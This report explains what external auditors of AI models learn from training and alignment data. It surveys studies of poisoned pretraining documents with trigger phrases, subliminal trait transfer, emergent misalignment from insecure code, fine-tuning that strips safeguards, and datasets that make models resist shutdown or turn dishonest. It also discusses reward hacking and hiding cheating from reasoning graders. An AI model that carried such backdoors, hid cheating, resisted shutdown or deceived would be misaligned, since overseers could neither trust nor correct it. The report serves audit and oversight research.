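# What external auditors need to know about an AI system's training and alignment data

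## Training data, alignment data and the work of an external auditor

An external audit of an AI system is a structured examination by people who do not work for its developer. Lawmakers and developers increasingly rely on these audits to establish whether a model is safe to release. Auditors usually test the finished model by asking it questions and studying its answers. They seldom see the text it learned from or the record of which answers were rewarded during training. Whether this matters depends on what that material is and how it affects the model.

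### How developers make a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Developers of the strongest models publish little about their data. The clearest worked example comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, which released its Olmo 3 models with their data and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of training. The larger model, Olmo 3 Think 32B, has 32 billion weights and writes out its reasoning before it answers.

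In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in about 5.5 trillion tokens of text from web pages, academic papers and similar sources. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Ai2 followed this with 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on selected mathematics, code and question-answering, and another 100 billion to get the model used to long documents. The midtraining data deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning. An auditor who asked only for the data used after this point would miss material that already shapes how the model answers.

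The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on examples of the answers a developer wants. Ai2 used about 2.25 million examples. More than 70 percent were mathematics, science and code, and just under 4 percent came from collections devoted to safety. Other language models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the answers. The team then filtered out incomplete reasoning, mentions of other developers and reasoning that reflected Chinese political values, among other things. Nobody could learn about the filter for political values by questioning the finished model.

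In preference training, the developer takes two answers to the same prompt and adjusts the model to make the better one more likely. Some developers first use such pairs to train a reward model, which scores answers, but Ai2 trained Olmo 3 directly on the pairs. In many projects people choose the better answer. For Olmo 3's 200,000 pairs, the team took the "chosen" answer from a strong model, Qwen 3 32B, and the "rejected" one from a far weaker model of the same family. So when a developer says it used preference data, an auditor still has to ask whether people chose the answers and, if so, who those people were.

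The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model practises. Olmo 3 Think had roughly 105,000 prompts to practise on, and automatic graders scored its attempts. For mathematics, a program compared the answer with a reference and gave 1 or 0. For code, it ran tests. For open-ended chat, another language model gave a mark between 0 and 1. The training program compares each attempt with the others at the same prompt:

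A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i and G is the number of attempts. A positive A_i makes that attempt's tokens more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice. Each success gets an A_i of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all eight succeed, every A_i is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The formula reflects only the grader's reward, not what the developer meant, so if a program passes the tests by cheating and the grader gives it a 1, training makes the cheat more likely.

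Each stage leaves behind a dataset, settings, logs and checkpoints (saved versions of the model). Reinforcement learning also produces rollouts, which are records of the model's individual attempts. Olmo 3's rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each. Rollouts and their scores are the closest thing to a direct record of what training rewarded.

These records can keep an auditor from misreading a change in test scores. Ai2 later continued the reinforcement learning of Olmo 3 Think 32B from 750 steps to 2,300 and released the result as Olmo 3.1. It used the same prompts, which included no collection devoted to safety, yet the model's score on Ai2's safety tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6. Anyone who saw only the two scores would probably assume, wrongly, that Ai2 had added safety data.

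The training stages differ greatly in size. For the earlier OLMo 2, *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports 22.4 terabytes of pretraining text, compared with 939,000 SFT examples, 378,000 preference samples and 29,900 samples for reinforcement learning. An auditor could search the alignment data (everything that shapes behaviour after pretraining) on modest hardware, but searching the pretraining text requires special tools. Rollouts fall somewhere between the two because each prompt yields many long attempts.

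### Stated intentions and training data

Some developers publish a document that describes how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) defines as "our public description of how we want our models to behave". OpenAI does not present the Spec as a description of how its models actually behave. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, quotes the company's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. OpenAI has also tried to measure the gap, and put the overall compliance of its later GPT-5 models in the mid-to-high 80s.

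Training data connects an AI system's governing document to its behaviour. Anthropic calls the governing document for its Claude models a constitution. According to *Claude’s new constitution*, Claude itself uses the document to generate training material: conversations where it might be relevant, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses. Outsiders can read the constitution and test Claude, but the generated conversations and rankings stay with the company. Even a sincere intention could fail at this stage, for instance if the conversations covered some situations extensively and others hardly at all. Anthropic itself asks readers to keep the "gap between intention and reality in mind".

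*Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, gives a further reason for auditors to see the data: training even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how a model understands itself. For example, a model might be trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this does not serve the person. It might generalise to caring more about covering itself than about the person's needs. The rule itself would look harmless, so an auditor would need to check how often the training examples applied it where it did not fit.

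An external auditor can use a developer's published intentions to tell whether a behavior is a fault or a policy. For example, if a model declines to give an opinion on an election, the developer may have intended that.

### Who the auditors are and what they can see

There are several kinds of external auditor. Nonprofit testers such as METR examine new models for dangerous abilities, usually by agreement with the developer. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, also test models. Academics often study public products without asking permission. Commercial auditors work for a fee, for example on the bias audits that New York City requires for automated hiring tools. A tester who depends on a developer's goodwill can lose access, and a paid auditor has the developer as a client. Academics who work without permission keep their independence, but the US National Telecommunications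 and Information Administration (NTIA) warned that they risk claims for breach of contract or of terms of service.

In *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), NTIA sensibly argues that the access third parties get should depend on the question they are investigating. Inputs and outputs may be enough to find out whether a system has produced unlawful discrimination, but estimating the damage a malicious user could do with a large language model may take much more.

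*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) supplies the standard vocabulary for these differences. Black-box access lets an auditor only send a model inputs and see its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine and modify the weights and the model's internal activity. Grey-box access gives a partial view of the inside, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. These three terms are older and come from software testing, and the paper added two more. De facto white-box access lets an auditor run any white-box procedure on a model without being able to copy its weights. Outside-the-box access means information about how a developer built and deployed the model, including its data, code, documents and internal test results. This information can range from a short public summary to full training records,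 and later researchers have proposed scales for grading such access.

They argue against relying on queries alone, first because a model accepts so many possible inputs that auditors can try only a small fraction and must guess which ones to try. A run of good answers cannot show that the model never gives bad ones, and auditors will probably miss a fault that only an unusual phrase triggers. Auditors also cannot tell from outside whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter in front of it. And a developer that knows the test can change the model's answers on it without fixing the underlying flaw.

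White-box access helps with some of this. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model suspected of pandering to its users' political views. Queries can only provide examples where it did or did not. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether the user had revealed conservative or liberal views, that would be much stronger evidence that the answers do not depend on those views. But white-box access does not replace information about training. Under the paper's scheme, an auditor who has only the weights still cannot evaluate the data.

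*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access (querying a system without seeing its internals) as the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited, whatever its design, and exposes less of the developer's intellectual property. An audit based only on documents would be weak, since the model might behave quite differently from what they describe. But query results only cover the inputs that someone thought to test.

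Developers have real reasons to limit auditors' access, since weights and data are trade secrets, some data contain personal information, and a leak could help people misuse the model. Casper and colleagues reply that other industries manage comparable risks. Their suggestions include interfaces that let auditors run white-box tests without copying the weights, secure rooms on the developer's premises, and confidentiality rules like those that bind financial auditors.

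### Four questions for an audit

An auditor who could see the training records would want them for something in particular. Four questions cover most of it.

1. Did the developer train the model on the test?
2. What dangerous knowledge went into the model?
3. Which behaviour did training reward, and did anyone grade the written reasoning itself?
4. What in training caused an observed misbehaviour?

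Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data, inflates scores. Ettinger and colleagues cut each test question into overlapping runs of eight tokens and removed alignment examples that matched at least half of those runs. A reworded question could pass this filter, but since the data are public, anyone who doubts the threshold can try another. The same report cites research on models whose midtraining data contained the evaluation. In those models, spurious rewards worked as well as true ones, and researchers who did not know about the data might have credited their training method. A contaminated safety test would mislead in a similar way, because the model may refuse requests it has seen before and comply with the same requests in other words.

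A model's refusal to answer does not show that it lacks the information. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An auditor therefore wants to know what dual-use data the developer included in training and what it filtered out. Dual-use data, such as virology papers or code for breaking into computers, has legitimate uses but could also help someone cause serious harm. A capable model might still work out some harmful information from harmless data, but a dataset without dual-use material is much better evidence than refusals that the model lacks that information.

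To answer the third question, an auditor needs the practice tasks, the graders and preferably a sample of scored rollouts. The clause about reasoning matters because developers and testers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, for signs that it is planning something it should not. If a grader marks down any reasoning that mentions cheating, training will favour attempts whose reasoning does not mention it, whether or not they cheat. The absence of such reasoning is then no longer good evidence that the model did not cheat. In Olmo 3's benchmark tests, the team removed the reasoning before the scorer saw an answer. Developers also have to choose whether each grader used in training sees the reasoning, and an auditor cannot tell from the finished model what they chose.

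The cause of a misbehaviour is the hardest thing to establish from the records. Searching the data may turn up examples that resemble the misbehaviour, and checkpoints can show when it first appeared, but neither proves that the examples caused it. The convincing test is to remove them and retrain. This is usually impractical for pretraining data, because pretraining takes so long. Olmo 3's took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors. Its later stages took about nine days, including repeated runs, so experiments on alignment data are much more feasible, at least for someone who has the data.

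### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

How many of these questions an outsider can pursue without the developer's help depends first on what the developer has released.

Anthropic's Claude is a closed model. Anthropic keeps the weights, and everyone else can only query the model. Auditors therefore start with black-box access and depend on the company for anything further. Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is an open-weight model. Anyone can download and modify its weights, but most of its training data remains unpublished. Ai2 notes that researchers often have a model's final weights but none of the checkpoints, data or code that would explain them.

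Some researchers have tried to recover training data from a model's weights. *Extracting alignment data in open models* describes prompting OLMo 2 with only the markers that open a user's turn, letting it generate text, and comparing the output with its SFT examples. The comparison was possible only because Ai2 had published those examples. With most open-weight models, nobody outside the developer could check whether such text reproduced training data or was made up by the model.

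Olmo 3 is a fully open model, released with its weights, training data and training code. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, of November 2026, has since announced a family of five smaller models, with up to 2.7 billion weights and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. These are base models, so they can help little with questions about which behaviour a developer rewarded. Olmo 3 is more useful for those questions, but other companies' models wrote most of its SFT answers. An auditor looking for the source of a habit may therefore trace it to an answer by DeepSeek R1 and get no further, because DeepSeek has not released the data behind R1.

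## Experiments on whether knowing the data helps an auditor

When one model writes another's training data, as Qwen and DeepSeek models did for Olmo 3, it can pass on habits that no reader would find in the text. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In the same year, Betley and colleagues made a model's general behaviour worse by training it on insecure code, and another team planted a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes by adding a few hundred documents to their pretraining data. These results raise the question of how much an auditor gains from seeing the data, since a few documents or harmless-looking text can change a model.

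### Small or harmless-looking data that changes a model

In a subliminal learning experiment, researchers give a teacher model a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that tells it, for example, to love cats. They then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats, and ask it to name its favourite animal. The student often says cats. Cloud and colleagues got this result reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and for a few animals with the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. Their filter removed 23 to 38 percent of the number data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), but the student still picked up the trait.

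The effect is fragile, however. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace it to a cheap and common method of fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a model's original weight matrix W₀ alone and learns a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are two thin matrices, α sets the strength of the correction, and the rank r limits its complexity. In their experiments, the trait transferred most strongly at intermediate ranks, and the transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the wording around the question. They trained one Qwen student with Qwen's default system prompt on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With the same prompt at test time, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers, up from 8.9 percent before training. With no system prompt, it did so in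 only 12.9 percent.

The LoRA explanation may not cover the original GPT results, which Nief and colleagues could not examine because OpenAI does not give details of its fine-tuning procedure. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's service as training all the weights. If so, something besides LoRA must have produced those results. In a case like Olmo 3, a trait would also have to pass between different models. Cloud and colleagues' attempts at this mostly failed, but *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites later work in which traits did cross between architectures when the teacher wrote ordinary prose.

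Emergent misalignment starts from data with a visible fault. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. On subjects unrelated to code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Others have since repeated the result. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* found lower alignment scores in all four model families it tested, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the same kind of damage after training on bad advice. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more harm than obviously wrong advice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) note in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage varies across test questions.

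Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. An auditor who saw only the answers could not have told the harmful dataset from the apparently harmless one with the same code.

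Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Conditional misalignment*, that the second control was less harmless than it had seemed. They retested GPT-4.1 models trained on it and again found almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they added text about preparing class materials to the questions, 7.1 percent of answers were misaligned.

They found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, which is closer to how a developer would train a model. GPT-4o models looked fine on the standard questions even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the mixture. But when the researchers asked for answers formatted as a Python string, a model trained on 20 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time. After further training on 10,000 ordinary conversations, a GPT-4o model first trained only on insecure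 code gave misaligned answers to just 0.41 percent of the Python-formatted questions. Later training can therefore remove most of the misalignment, but an auditor can't tell from a standard test whether it has.

Another worry is that an outsider could tamper with the web pages from which developers collect pretraining text. To test this, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents meant to make it produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. One hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight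 models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

Gibberish is a crude behaviour, and the team did not check whether it would survive realistic alignment training. There is some reason to doubt that it would. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied planted text that made models favour one named entity over another. After supervised fine-tuning, models with 65 million weights kept about 40 percent of the effect, and models with 1.3 billion kept less than 15 percent. These models were small and the tampering was of a different kind, so the results do not settle whether gibberish would survive in large models.

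### What a summary, a sample or a full search would catch

A summary by topic would have revealed none of this, because it would have listed number sequences, Python exercises and web text, all of which are normal training data. A longer summary would help only if the developer already knew that something was wrong and wrote it down.

How much a random sample helps depends on how common the bad examples are. If they make up a fraction f of the data, the chance that a sample of n examples contains at least one is

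1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

In Betley and colleagues' original dataset every answer had a flaw, so a programmer who knew about security would need to read only a few. If one example in twenty were bad, a sample of 60 would include at least one about 95 percent of the time. Six thousand insecure answers mixed into an SFT set as large as Olmo 3's would be 0.27 percent of it, and an auditor would have to read about 1,100 examples for the same chance. That is tedious but possible. (It is unclear whether so thin a mixture would still do harm.)

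A random sample is close to useless, however, for finding planted pretraining documents. If the clean documents in Souly and colleagues' largest training sets were about as long as the planted ones, roughly one document in 620,000 was planted. A random sample of 10,000 documents would then have had less than a 2 percent chance of including a planted one, and an auditor would have needed to sample nearly two million for a 95 percent chance.

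A full search works better when the auditor knows what to look for. A program that scans code for known vulnerabilities could check a whole SFT set, and a search for strings of random tokens would probably turn up documents full of gibberish. Planted text that reads normally would be harder to find, because the auditor would have to guess its subject or trigger phrase.

Even a full search would not find the teacher's love of cats in a list of numbers, because the signal is at least partly statistical. In an experiment on small models, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws from the same teacher's distribution of first numbers, and 40 to 92 percent of the transfer remained. An auditor with all the data could therefore notice that some numbers were oddly frequent, but would have no way to infer a love of cats from that. Knowing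 which model wrote the data and what system prompt it had at the time would be far more useful. A developer could disclose both in a few lines without releasing any data.

Auditors who read the data closely may also fail to predict its effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for fine-tuning datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in an unrelated way, such as making it resist being shut down. The search produced 6,575 such datasets, most with about 150 prompts and answers. Machine learning researchers who read examples from 64 of the datasets predicted the side effect correctly in 63 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. A frontier language model was correct in 86 percent.

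The search that produced these datasets favoured unpredictable side effects, so everyday training data is presumably easier to judge. But the problem does occur in practice. Ye and colleagues cite a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic had the dataset all along, yet it turned out after deployment that training on it had made the model more dishonest. An auditor who obtains data like this would do better to fine-tune a small model on it and test the result than to rely on reading it. Many of Ye and colleagues' datasets had the same effect on other models, including larger ones, as on the 1.7-billion-weight model used in the search.

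### Auditors with the data and auditors without it

The most direct test of whether the data helps is to give it to some auditors and not to others. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, mention an auditing exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. The successful team had both the weights and the data, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

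Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, did separate the effect of seeing the data from the effect of querying the model. Some developers let customers fine-tune their models, and a customer can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on data that looks innocent. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 audit thirteen fine-tuned models, eight malicious and five benign, twenty times each. It scored each model's risk, and they varied what it could use to do so. The table gives the share of audits of malicious models that raised a flag, at a threshold where about 1 percent of audits of benign models wrongly did so.

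| What the auditor could use | Malicious audits caught |
|---|---|
| Queries to the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The fine-tuning data | 23.1% |
| Queries and the data | 20.3% |
| Queries, the data, and harmful requests adapted to what the data showed | 47.7% |
| All of the tools, including summaries of the whole dataset | 56.2% |

Auditors with only the data did far better than auditors who could only query the model, and the data helped most when they used it to decide what to test. Many of the malicious models misbehaved only when a request resembled their training data in a particular way. An auditor who had not seen the data was unlikely to find the right form of request, much as the standard questions missed the problem in Dubiński and colleagues' models. But looking at a few examples was often not enough when the harmful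 ones were rare or when the data came from a misaligned teacher through subliminal learning.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because each set of tools was tested on only 100 benign audits, so the 1 percent threshold depends on a single false alarm. One configuration with nearly all the tools caught 4.2 percent at that threshold and 59.5 percent when the researchers allowed 5 percent false alarms. The task was also easier than most external audits would be. The auditor had the model from before fine-tuning, knew that any problem must come from one dataset, and could summarise all of that dataset. Nobody has run the same comparison on the millions of alignment examples behind a frontier model. Still, the large gap between 1.4 and 23.1 percent is the best evidence so far that the data itself helps.

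### Substitutes for the training data

If a developer will not share its data, an auditor with white-box access might look for traces of it inside the model. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DANGERLENS* on Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights. They trained two versions at each size, one on 1,000 examples of safe answers and the other on 1,000 examples of harmful answers followed by the same safety training. On 320 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, none of the models complied more than about 0.4 percent of the time on average, so an auditor with black-box access would have judged the two versions equally safe.

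The researchers then used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activity partway through its computation into words from its vocabulary. They took the top 20 words at four points in each answer. A language model that wasn't told which version the words came from judged whether each one named a concrete harmful goal or a means to one. When refusing, models with the harmful history generally had more such words in their lists. The gap was largest in the 4-billion-weight models, averaging 0.106 words per list of 20, or about one extra word in every nine or ten lists.

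The hidden difference appeared when the researchers gave both versions new harmful training. After 200 examples, the 4-billion-weight model with the harmful history complied with 44.8 percent of the benchmark requests, compared with 32.9 percent for the version without it. By 800 examples the gap had closed. An earlier stage of training can therefore leave a model easier to corrupt even though its answers look the same, which matters a good deal for open-weight models.

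It is much less clear that an auditor could use this method in place of the training records. Yang and colleagues could see a small difference because they had a twin of each model without the harmful history. An external auditor has only one model, and an average of a tenth of a word would be hard to interpret without a comparison. The result also depended on the method, since the gap in the smallest model vanished with a simpler lens. Finally, the main comparison has no third version that received an equal amount of harmless extra training, so extra training of any kind could explain part of the difference.

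Records of what a model did in earlier tests might also substitute for training data, and developers may find them easier to share. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested how useful they are with Petri, a tool in which an auditor model invents a scenario to provoke a certain behaviour from a target model. Judge models then score the result from 1 to 10. The auditors were GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and the targets were Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The behaviours tested were compliance with harmful instructions, sycophancy (here, backing a bad code change under pressure from the user) and reward hacking (here, using an unintended workaround on a coding task that could not be done properly). Some auditors got transcripts of the target's past performance on a related benchmark, some got a real codebase to draw on, and some got nothing extra.

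The transcripts apparently gave the auditor little help with reward hacking. Scores rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1, when the auditor received the transcripts together with the abstract of the benchmark's paper. But most of the increase remained when the researchers supplied the abstract alone, apparently because the auditor had learned from it what sort of scenario to build. With a different description of reward hacking, the transcripts made no clear difference. They had no consistent effect on the other two behaviours either.

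The codebase made the audits less effective at provoking bad behaviour. With Grok 4.5 as the auditor, it cut the average reward hacking score from 4.8 to 1.3 for one target and from 3.9 to 1.8 for the other. With GPT-5.6 as the auditor, scores were already near the bottom of the scale, so they could not fall much. Slater and colleagues suggest that the codebase may have made the auditor less inventive, or that the targets cheat less when a task looks real. If the second explanation is right, the lower scores may be closer to how the models behave in actual use. The results do not show which explanation is right, because nobody knows the true rate of reward hacking in actual use.

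This is only indirect evidence about training records, because benchmark transcripts, unlike scored rollouts, do not show what training rewarded. But the study suggests that giving an automated auditor transcripts alone is not enough, and that a paragraph explaining what they are about may help more.

Auditors can also try to make up for limited access with more queries or more computing power. Goyal and colleagues measured how far this works. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks, and varied the number of queries, the size of the probe and how much of the model's internal activity the probe could access. The word "data" in their title refers to an auditor's queries and the model's responses, not to the model's training data.

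For the last two tasks, they scored the probes by AUROC, which is the chance that a probe ranks a random bad case above a random good one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Queries and computing power | With larger probes, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10; access to internals cut it by 0.01 to 0.03 |
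| Detect a developer that reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to internals | AUROC about 0.50 from predictions alone, however many queries; about 0.19 higher on average with full access |
| Detect lies by a language model | Four models with 24 to 72 billion weights | Access to one internal layer | AUROC 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers; 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer; 0.98 with 3,000 and one layer |

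An auditor who collects enough of a model's outputs can estimate the gap between two groups well, because the gap is a property of those outputs. But the auditor can't tell from outputs alone, however many there are, whether the developer has replaced the real ones with plausible false ones. These results support NTIA's view that the right access depends on the question. They also mean a developer could sometimes offer more queries instead of access to the model's internals.

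The lie detectors generalized poorly, though. Probes with full access and the most transcripts reached an average AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds, where additional transcripts often made them slightly worse. An auditor who knew which kinds of dishonesty a model's training might have rewarded could at least choose better examples for the detector. Goyal and colleagues did not test this, but they name access to training data as one of the resources their method could measure next.

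## Two proposed scales for how much auditors should be told

Egler and colleagues measured how much one small fine-tuning dataset helped an auditor. Nobody has done the same for most of what a developer could disclose about a frontier model, such as the makeup of its pretraining text or the rules of its filters. Auditors and developers still have to agree on what auditors will be told, and in January 2026 two groups of researchers published scales meant to help. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) grades the access that evaluators get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades the confidence that an audit's conclusions deserve, then sets out the access that each grade requires.

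### Three levels of training-data disclosure

Charnock and colleagues designed their scale for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack. It separates access to the model, information about the model and time. The information comes in four kinds: training data, the settings in which the developer deploys the model, the developer's own test results, and safety mitigations (safeguards such as input filters and training to refuse). For each kind they define minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure. These are the levels for training data:

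| Level | What the developer tells the evaluator |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Topics, websites and other sources it excluded; dual-use topics it included; the model specification; the domains that fine-tuning and safety training covered |
| Substantial | The proportion of the dataset that contains dual-use information; an estimate of how much dual-use data got past the filters; how common dual-use topics are in each language and in each medium, such as text or images |
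| Comprehensive | The dataset's makeup in figures, by category, by language and by real or synthetic origin; how the developer chose the data, including its human contractors, its rules for inclusion and exclusion, its filtering and its removal of duplicates; how it generated synthetic data and checked that the data was safe; controlled querying of the datasets |

Disclosure is meant to help an evaluator infer which dangerous abilities a model may have learned and assess the safety measures the developer applied to the data. Charnock and colleagues say the choice of level depends on how a company weighs accurate evaluations against the risk of leaks. The minimal items suit a company that puts secrecy first, but they give only a rough indication of what the model can do. The substantial items allow an evaluator to anticipate particular capabilities and aim tests at them. Comprehensive disclosure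 suits a company that puts accuracy first or can protect what it shares, but competitors could copy the company's methods of choosing data, and adversaries could exploit what they learn about its safety training.

The minimal list includes a model specification, such as the one OpenAI already publishes, but this hardly belongs there because it contains almost no information about the data.

Charnock and colleagues class the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests as safety mitigations rather than training data. They place them at the comprehensive level, together with collections of adversarial prompts that could help an attacker if they leaked. An evaluator with minimal or substantial disclosure would therefore know which domains safety training covered without seeing any of the examples. This caution makes sense for prompts that work as attacks, but less sense for ordinary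 refusals, which an evaluator needs to see to tell whether a model has learned a general rule or was trained on something close to the test question.

### Access levels and the word "appropriate"

Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into three access levels. At Access Level 1 (AL1), evaluators can query the model before release, earlier checkpoints, and a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse. They can also read the model's chain of thought and switch off the filters around it. They get the minimal information about training data and at least 20 business days. At AL2, they can also fine-tune the model on their own data and see the probabilities of its output tokens. AL3 adds white-box access, a detailed breakdown of the datasets, the methods used to choose data, and the safety training sets. It also gives evaluators more than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues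 suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models with significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the evaluation.

AL2 is supposed to come with "substantial information", but its entry for training data repeats AL1. The substantial items in the table, including the estimate of what got past the filters, have no access level of their own. Charnock and colleagues explain that no frontier company appears to have disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires, although they think companies could probably manage the risks of disclosing more.

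Extra information is worth less to evaluators who have no time to use it, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The 20-business-day figure comes from the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI as having signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

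The safety chapter commits signatories to external evaluations of their most advanced models, with some exceptions. According to the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, evaluators must receive information "including" model specifications, "relevant training data", test sets and past results, "as appropriate" for the risk and the method of evaluation. The glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, and "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means the methods that developers of such models accept as the best, and the state of the art means the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice.

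Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods. This mapping is a problem because it bases the standard on what developers already do. If no frontier company discloses more than lists of topics, such lists become both best practice and the state of the art.

The Code can support a stricter reading. It names training data itself, which is more than a description of it. One of its recitals adds that appropriate measures will often be at least state of the art, unless a developer can conclusively rule out the risk by simpler means. Ai2 released all of Olmo 3's data, which suggests that state-of-the-art disclosure goes well beyond a list of topics, although Ai2 had fewer commercial secrets to protect. Charnock and colleagues accept that the Code leaves room for disagreement and that meeting either of the first two standards may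 not be enough to comply with it. They worked from public information, so some companies may tell evaluators more in private.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a whole company, including the models it uses only internally, its security and how it makes decisions about safety. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes this as the most expansive audit scope called for in the literature. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how far readers can rely on an audit.

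| Level | Length and estimated cost | What the auditor gets on training | What an audit can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The company's statements about its training processes | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed training runs; any deliberate concealment |
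| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Subsets of the training data; samples of training and testing logs; records of how the company used its computing power | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems in anything the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The training data; detailed logs with cryptographic proof of their origin | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware |
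| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The ability to inspect training data; tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty". Auditors get more access to the model, as well as more information, at each higher level. At AAL-1 they have mostly black-box access, plus the chain of thought and the raw scores behind each token. They get grey-box access at AAL-2 and white-box access at AAL-3. The two scales do not correspond exactly, because Charnock and colleagues do not give auditors token probabilities until AL2.

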